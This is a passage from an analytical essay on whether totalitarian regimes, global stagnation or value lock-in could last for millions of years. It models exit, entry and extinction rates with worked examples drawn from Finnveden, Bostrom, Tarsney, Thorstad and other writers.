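These are claims about feasibility, not likelihood. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime's exit rate has to average no more than about one in ten million a year, and for the same chance of lasting a trillion years, the average has to be a million times lower. Finnveden and his co-authors say they know of no credible objection to total stability based on drift, but they concede that they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift.

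### Causes nobody has thought of

People recognised many of the gravest risks to humanity only in recent decades, and Bostrom (2009) infers in *The Future of Humanity* that others probably remain to be discovered. There are likely to be undiscovered ways for a regime to fall, too. No ruler can guard against dangers that nobody has imagined, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the exit rate must always stay above some positive level.

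That conclusion is wrong because doubt about a calculated exit rate can raise the estimated chance of exit in the near term without setting a minimum for the rate itself. Suppose an analyst calculates that a regime's exit rate is one in a trillion a year, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the true rate is 0.1%. The analyst should then estimate the chance of exit next year as 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten million times the calculated figure. But the regime still has about a 99% chance of lasting a million years, because the calculation is probably right. If the regime survives for 10,000 years, the analyst should lower the estimate for the following year to about one in two billion.

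Unknown dangers would keep the exit rate above a fixed floor only if they went on threatening the regime forever without becoming rarer or weaker. This is plausible for a society that keeps inventing things, but less plausible for one that has stopped, because new dangers might then become rarer. For example, the main uncertainty that Finnveden and his co-authors mention about controlling a regime's opponents is whether a computer attack could do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world that it couldn't do in a decentralised one. If new attacks are always possible, the risk may never go away, but if the regime's software has a limited number of flaws and nobody adds new ones, the risk could shrink as engineers repair them.

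Physics provides a better argument for a floor on the exit rate. Like the finite memory in the previous section, a regime that depends on a fixed number of machines always has some chance of losing them all at once. With a thousand computers, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all of them failing in the same year is 1 in 10^6,000. This keeps the exit rate above zero, but the regime would almost certainly run out of usable energy long before such a failure.

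### Why a stagnation is harder to maintain

Everything so far concerns a single regime. A worldwide stagnation may be more fragile, because it could end if one society anywhere started to make progress again and the others copied it or fell under its influence. Suppose there are 100 independent societies and each has a 0.01% chance of escaping in a given year. The chance that at least one escapes is

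1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 0.995%

or about 1% a year. A single society would stay stagnant for 10,000 years on average, but the stagnation of the whole world would last only about a century.

| Independent societies | Yearly chance that at least one escapes | Mean length of stagnation | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
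| 100 | 1% | 100 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 years | less than 1 in 10^43 |

Extra copies make a regime safer because an enemy has to destroy all of them. Stagnation is harder to sustain across many societies, since it ends if any one of them escapes. For a world of 100 independent societies to have a 90% chance of staying stagnant for 10,000 years, each society's exit rate would have to be about one in ten million a year.

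Past stagnations were local. A Happier World's video summary of the stagnation chapter in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives the examples of ancient Greece after 300 BC and the Islamic world from the twelfth century, where progress slowed after a period of great achievement. In both cases, other societies later made discoveries that spread. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson considers places that use a powerful new form of government for different ends. Some would adapt badly and others well, and he thinks this variation would be highly adaptive in the long run, though the transition might be painful.

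Bostrom asks what could hold the whole world at a plateau not far above its present level of technology. He doubts that physical laws would do it, because they seem to allow much more advanced forms of organisation. Difficulty alone wouldn't be enough either, because humanity should eventually get through even a long series of steps if each one is feasible. The barrier would have to be impossible to overcome by trial and error or by building and testing one part at a time. It would also have to block every route to a radically different human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

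Bostrom also considers a deliberate or unintended refusal to develop technology any further. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, even though innovation now looks unstoppable. The refusal would have to apply everywhere, so that no country or underground movement could carry on the research, and survive attempts to overturn it for tens of thousands of years or more. Whatever caused the refusal also couldn't transform the human condition. If a world government used mind control or total surveillance to stop research, Bostrom thinks the result might no longer count as a plateau in human life. Someone who fears stagnation may not care about this last condition, since a society under mind control could still be stagnant.

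Bostrom also applies the total-hazard rule to a world that repeatedly collapses and recovers. He says the cycle will end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero fast enough. He thinks a plateau might be somewhat more durable, because a very stable political system could keep everything from changing.

### When every society shares the same obstacle

The calculation for 100 societies depends on each having a separate chance of escape, but MacAskill's reasons for expecting stagnation apply to every society at once. According to A Happier World, economists at Stanford and the London School of Economics conservatively estimate that each doubling of technological advancement takes four times as much research effort as the one before. If the first doubling took ten years and the number of researchers stayed constant, progress would never quite stop, but the second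 doubling would take 40 years and the sixth more than 10,000.

More researchers would speed up innovation, but the video cites a United Nations projection that world population will level off at about 11 billion by the end of this century. According to *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review on the blog Crooked Timber, MacAskill thinks stagnation is inevitable because innovation keeps getting harder and fertility falls as countries grow richer. If every society that becomes rich enough to do advanced research also has too few children to keep it going, then a hundred such societies don't have a hundred independent chances of escaping stagnation. The video suggests that AI might remove this limit by doing the research itself, and one society that managed this might be enough.

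The length of a stagnation also depends on which resources it uses up. A Happier World argues that if the world had stayed at 1920s technology, it would have run out of fossil fuels and society would have collapsed. Suppose 100 stagnant societies have enough fuel for 200 years, and each has a 0.01% chance of escape per year until the fuel runs out and a 0.0001% chance per year afterwards. There is about a 14% chance that none of them escapes before the fuel runs out. In that case, the joint exit rate falls from 1% a year to 0.01%, and the stagnation lasts another 10,000 years on average instead of another 100.

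Governments can also create a shared obstacle without forming a world state. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how policy in areas like medicine, finance and nuclear power has converged worldwide because officials belong to one community and are reluctant to depart far from its consensus. A hundred countries that follow the same restrictive rules may amount to only a few independent experiments.

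With a single world authority, the number of societies might not matter. Suppose the authority can suppress research everywhere and has a 0.01% chance of losing control each year. The stagnation can't end until the authority loses control, so it lasts at least 10,000 years on average, whether there are a hundred societies or a million. The Crooked Timber review objects that such an authority would need the agreement of the great powers, which it considers utopian at a time of growing stress from climate change. If so, such an authority is less likely to arise, but one that did arise could still maintain the stagnation for as long as it kept control.

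## If the expected duration is finite, how much does that matter?

A regime with a constant exit rate has a finite expected duration, but that duration could be a century or a billion years. People who fear a permanent regime usually have a deadline in mind, even if they say "forever", and a regime that lasts until then does the harm they feared. So we can ask how low the exit rate must be for a regime to reach various deadlines.

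If the exit rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting T years is exp(−hT). For this chance to equal q, the rate must be

h = −ln(q)/T

| Deadline | Yearly rate for an even chance | Yearly rate for a 90% chance | How many times lower than 0.5% a year (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 47 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 47,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 47 million |

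The last column uses 0.5% because pre-modern states ended at about that rate. If a world government eliminated 99% of the hazard those states faced, its exit rate would be 0.005% a year. It would then have a 95% chance of lasting a thousand years but less than one chance in 10^21 of lasting a million. The thousand-year probability would be enough to justify Caplan's fear, but somebody worried about the next million years would have to expect the rate to fall nearly five hundredfold further.

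For a person born under the regime, the deadline is more like 80 years. Even at an exit rate of 0.5% a year, the regime has a 67% chance of outlasting them.

In their Forethought text on AGI and lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require a lock-in of values to last at least millions of years, not forever, and to substantially affect how valuable humanity's long-run future is. One of their examples ends after a billion years, when humanity's descendants meet aliens. They could therefore concede that every regime eventually falls without weakening their argument much.

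### The race with extinction

Suppose a regime has a constant 0.1% chance each year of an exit that lets people recover, and a 0.02% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Its total chance of ending is 0.12% a year, so it lasts 833 years on average. But the catastrophe accounts for a sixth of that chance, so about 17% of such regimes last until extinction.

In general, if a is the exit rate and b is the extinction rate, extinction comes first with probability b/(a + b), which depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were a thousand times lower, the average duration would rise to 833,000 years, but the probability would still be 17%. So you can't tell from the expected duration whether people will ever escape.

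Estimates of the extinction rate vary widely. Tarsney notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) that published estimates generally imply at least 0.01% a year. The highest he knows of is from Martin Rees, who gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies about 0.69% a year. (Other readers take Rees to mean a collapse of civilisation, which people might survive.) Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing human extinction, uses 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, as its working figure for a pessimist.

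| Yearly chance of extinction | Extinction comes first if the exit rate is 0.1% | Extinction comes first if the exit rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.02% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.22% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.69% | 87% | 58% |

These estimates describe a world of rival powers, and a world government might face less danger because it would have no rival to fight in a nuclear war. A stagnation doesn't have this advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that once any risky technology exists, further development can reduce the danger by speeding up the invention of safeguards and making society rich enough to pay for them. In their model, the growth rate that minimises the total risk is typically above zero.

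### Regimes that come back

The constant-rate argument covers one unbroken spell of rule, but another regime may take power later. Suppose a free world has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a totalitarian government, and each such government has a 1% chance each year of collapsing. Free periods then last 1,000 years on average and regimes last 100, so in the long run the world spends 100 years out of every 1,100, or about 9% of the time, under totalitarian rule.

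Over a million years, this comes to about 900 regimes and 91,000 years of oppression. The longest-lived of the 900 would typically last only seven or eight centuries. Someone who cares about total oppression should therefore worry about how often regimes arise as well as how long each one lasts.

The return of regimes also limits how much good it does to prevent any particular one. Compare two worlds with the same entry rate a and exit rate b, one of which starts under a regime while the other starts free. In each world, the chance P of being under a regime changes at the rate

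dP/dt = a(1 − P) − bP

If we subtract one equation from the other, the difference D between the two worlds follows dD/dt = −(a + b)D. It starts at 1, so

D(t) = exp(−(a + b)t)

Adding this up over all time gives 1/(a + b), which is 91 years in the example. Preventing a regime that would have lasted 100 years on average therefore spares people an average of only 91 years of oppression, because the free world would eventually fall under a regime anyway.

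The effect is much larger for durable regimes. If the exit rate were one in a million a year, a regime would last a million years on average, but preventing it would spare people only about 1,000 years of its rule. With entry still at 0.1% a year, another equally durable regime would probably arise within a couple of thousand years. To gain more time, people would have to make takeovers rarer as well.

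In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a talk that preceded his paper of the same name, Tarsney (2019) uses this kind of decay to ask whether anyone can predictably influence the far future. He compares spending money to prevent human extinction with spending it to help poor people now. If the prevention succeeds, its benefit lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which the world's condition no longer depends on whether it succeeded. Such an event can be negative, such as a later war that wipes out humanity, or positive, such as another intelligent species evolving after humanity dies out and doing what humans would have done. Tarsney assumes that these events happen at a constant total rate r, so the chance that the benefit still exists after t years is exp(−rt).

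For a regime, the two kinds of event are its fall and a later takeover of the world that had avoided the regime, so r is a + b. Tarsney developed the model with extinction in mind, but he says in the 2023 paper that the model could also describe efforts to persistently improve political institutions.

In that paper, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.0135% a year. At that rate, the benefit lasts about 7,400 years on average. The threshold depends on several rough estimates, including that the money raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion and that people eventually settle other star systems at a tenth of the speed of light. A similar comparison for regimes would need its own estimates. But Tarsney's result shows that an effect can matter more than the alternatives without being permanent, and a few thousand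 years may be enough.

### Is lock-in bound to happen?

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the probability of having entered one is 63% after a thousand years and 99.3% after five thousand. Even at one in a million a year, it is 63% after a million years.

The argument assumes that stable states exist and can't show that they do. Human extinction is one, since it is permanent and Finnveden and his co-authors count it as a lock-in. If extinction has the same nonzero chance every year, society is certain to reach a stable state eventually, even if no government can ever make itself secure. To conclude that society will probably end up under a lasting regime, we would need separate reasons to believe that such a regime is possible and that it will arise before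 extinction.

A lasting regime wouldn't have to be a dictatorship. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the world's values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if there were no new technology left to develop, people no longer aged, and anyone could cheaply build AI systems that stayed loyal to any goal. It would also help if those systems were equally effective whatever their goals, because otherwise some values might keep displacing others.

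Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. That would include the capability to lock in a regime, if that is possible. But he adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

Somebody would also have to want to use it. Finnveden and his co-authors expect some people will. A libertarian group, for example, might try to make constraints on interfering with individual freedom last for a very long time. A much richer society could afford stability more easily, and countries with different values might build AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Finnveden and his co-authors think coordination and agreement are probably a much larger obstacle than cost. They also acknowledge that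 almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

If reluctance like this kept growing, the entry rate could fall fast enough for its total over all time to be finite, and society would then have some chance of staying open forever. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a society in which lock-in has become permanently very unlikely has already stabilised something. They are right, but a society that permanently refused to lock things in could leave almost everything else open to change.

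The argument also doesn't show which stable state a society will enter. Suppose there is a 0.03% chance each year of entering a good one and a 0.01% chance of entering a bad one. The society is certain to enter one of them eventually, with a 25% chance that it is the bad one. Halving the yearly chance of the bad one reduces this to 14%. So people who accept that lock-in is inevitable still have a strong reason to make the bad kind less likely.

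### When nobody knows the exit rate

So far the exit rate has been a known number. Suppose instead that an analyst has 99% credence that a new regime's exit rate is 1% a year and 1% credence that it is one in a million. The expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years

but the chance of survival falls to one half after only about 70 years. The low rate contributes 99% of the expected duration, although the analyst considers it very unlikely.

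| Credence that the exit rate is one in a million | Mean duration | Median duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,100 years | 69 years | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,100 years | 70 years | 1% |
| 10% | 100,100 years | 81 years | 10% |

To find the mean duration, we have to average the possible durations rather than the exit rates. The analyst's average exit rate is 0.99% a year, which would imply a mean duration of 101 years. That is too low by a factor of a hundred, because one of the possible durations is a million years. When two experts disagree about an exit rate, averaging their rates can leave out nearly all of the danger.

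In the 2023 paper, Tarsney makes the same point about r. If r is unknown, the estimate of it falls for as long as no nullifying event occurs, as the estimate for a surviving regime did earlier. In the distant future, it approaches the lowest rate the forecaster thought possible. In the analyst's case, it would be very close to one in a million after 2,000 years.

An analyst's forecast for the next century depends mainly on the exit rate they think most likely, but over the next million years it depends mainly on the lowest rate they take seriously. Lowering that rate from one in a million to one in a billion per year would raise the mean duration from about 10,000 years to about 10 million, while the chance of lasting a thousand years would stay at 1%. The analyst could not choose between the two rates from any historical record.

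The mean can also depend on very unlikely possibilities. A one-in-a-million credence in an exit rate of one in a trillion adds about a million years to the expected duration. Tarsney finds the same problem in his own model. The case for focusing on the far future looks robust if we maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. One remedy he describes is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, which would remove the one-in-a-million possibility from the mean. Ignoring the analyst's 1% would be much harder to justify, since people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks.

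Physics puts a limit on all of these averages. Tarsney ends his calculation after 10^14 years, roughly when the last stars burn out. With a cut-off like that, every regime has a finite expected duration, even one whose exit rate is exactly zero. We therefore learn nothing about a regime from the fact that its expected duration is finite.

### Lasting safety from extinction

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if its total hazard is finite. In *The Precipice*, Ord hopes that humanity will reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of extinction or an equally irreversible disaster is low and stays low. But if that risk stayed low without falling further, the disaster would only be delayed.

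Thorstad works out what a constant risk implies for the value of the future, using a model he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four times as much as one century. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much. Cutting the risk in this century alone by a fraction f gains only f·v, where v is the value of one century, so eliminating it gains one century's value. Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. He concludes that people who believe the risk is high have less reason to accept this claim, because a high risk in later centuries would soon destroy whatever they had saved.

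He thinks the best way out is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk is high for a few centuries and then becomes very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards. If the perils last two centuries, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving them, and reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If they last 50 centuries, the chance of survival is about 1 in 70,000, and the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

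Even the safe period in this example isn't very safe by the standards of the first table. A risk of 0.1% a century is about one in 100,000 a year, which gives humanity only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another million years. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about a hundred times lower.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe how the risk could keep falling. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity* explains that in this model the risk eventually falls exponentially to zero, which leaves a positive probability of surviving.

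Thorstad sets out the equation in Aschenbrenner's original version. If C is the output of consumption goods and H is the output of safety measures, the risk is

δ·C^ε·H^(−β)

where δ, ε and β are constants. Suppose ε and β are both 1. If consumption and safety both double, the risk stays the same, but if consumption doubles while safety quadruples, the risk halves. The result thus depends on safety growing fast enough relative to consumption. In a discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant suggests that the driving assumptions are that safety research reduces the risk exponentially and that it does so quickly, though they hadn't checked this.

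How fast the risk falls matters as much for humanity as it does for a regime. If the risk starts at Thorstad's 20% a century and halves every 35 years, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving forever. The chance drops to 32% if the risk halves every 350 years, and to about 1 in 80,000 if it halves every 3,500 years.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. In the original model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who believe the risk is high blame technology itself, especially AI and engineered diseases. He adds that safety research can create new dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards Earth. The later version of the model partly answers this first doubt by making the risk depend on the level of technology. Thorstad also doubts that real governments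 will choose the best policy, because safety benefits every country and each would prefer to leave the cost to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures, if extreme enough, can reverse their conclusion about faster technological growth.

### Doubting one kind of permanence and relying on the other

Some people dismiss the fear of permanent tyranny on the grounds that nothing lasts forever, yet hope that humanity will flourish for billions of years. Whether these views are consistent depends on why they doubt that tyranny can last.

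If every dictatorship must end because any event with some chance of happening must happen eventually, then humanity must go extinct for the same reason. A free society with a constant chance of falling into a permanent tyranny would also eventually do so. Likewise, anyone who expects unknown dangers to bring down every dictatorship should expect one to destroy humanity too, unless they can explain why such dangers are worse for dictators.

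They could give a reason that is specific to tyranny. For example, its subjects want to end it and will keep looking for ways to do so, whereas very few people want humanity to die out. The difference is real, and a regime's opponents can also learn from their failures, unlike a natural threat such as an asteroid. But a regime's rulers gain more from preventing its fall than most governments gain from preventing extinction. The rulers would lose their power, and perhaps their lives, whereas much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to other countries or to people who don't exist yet. That could lead a dictator to spend heavily on his own security while a free world spends too little on preventing extinction.

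The historical evidence for long survival is also better for humanity than for states. The longest-lived states lasted about two thousand years, whereas our species, according to Bostrom, has existed for about 200,000. By the rule of three, humanity's yearly extinction rate over that period was probably no higher than about 0.0015%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to count the years if humanity had died out. The record also mostly concerns natural dangers, and Bostrom thinks the greatest risks now come from human activity. It therefore gives little reason to hope that new weapons and machines will remain safe for a million years.

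Some proposals for making humanity safe would also make regimes more durable. Bostrom suggests that the risk of extinction might decline once superintelligent AI guides civilisation and people have settled other planets. For similar reasons, he thinks a civilisation that has reached a "posthuman" condition, in which technology has radically changed human life, might become less likely over time to revert. Neither change guarantees a good civilisation. A bad regime with superintelligent advisers and colonies on many planets might be just as hard to dislodge as a good one.

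Finnveden and his co-authors think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also think some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. They acknowledge that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures that a dictator would use.

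The overlap is greatest for those who hope that a single authority will manage the risk of extinction, perhaps with the help of AI. Thorstad leaves this proposal aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. Suppose such an authority kept the risk near zero but had a 0.5% chance of losing control each year. The protection would last 200 years on average. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, that yearly chance would have to be about one in ten million. Anyone who relies on the authority for that long accepts that a government can last a million years. To doubt that there will be a million-year tyranny, they would have to argue that tyrannies are less durable than this authority or less likely to arise.
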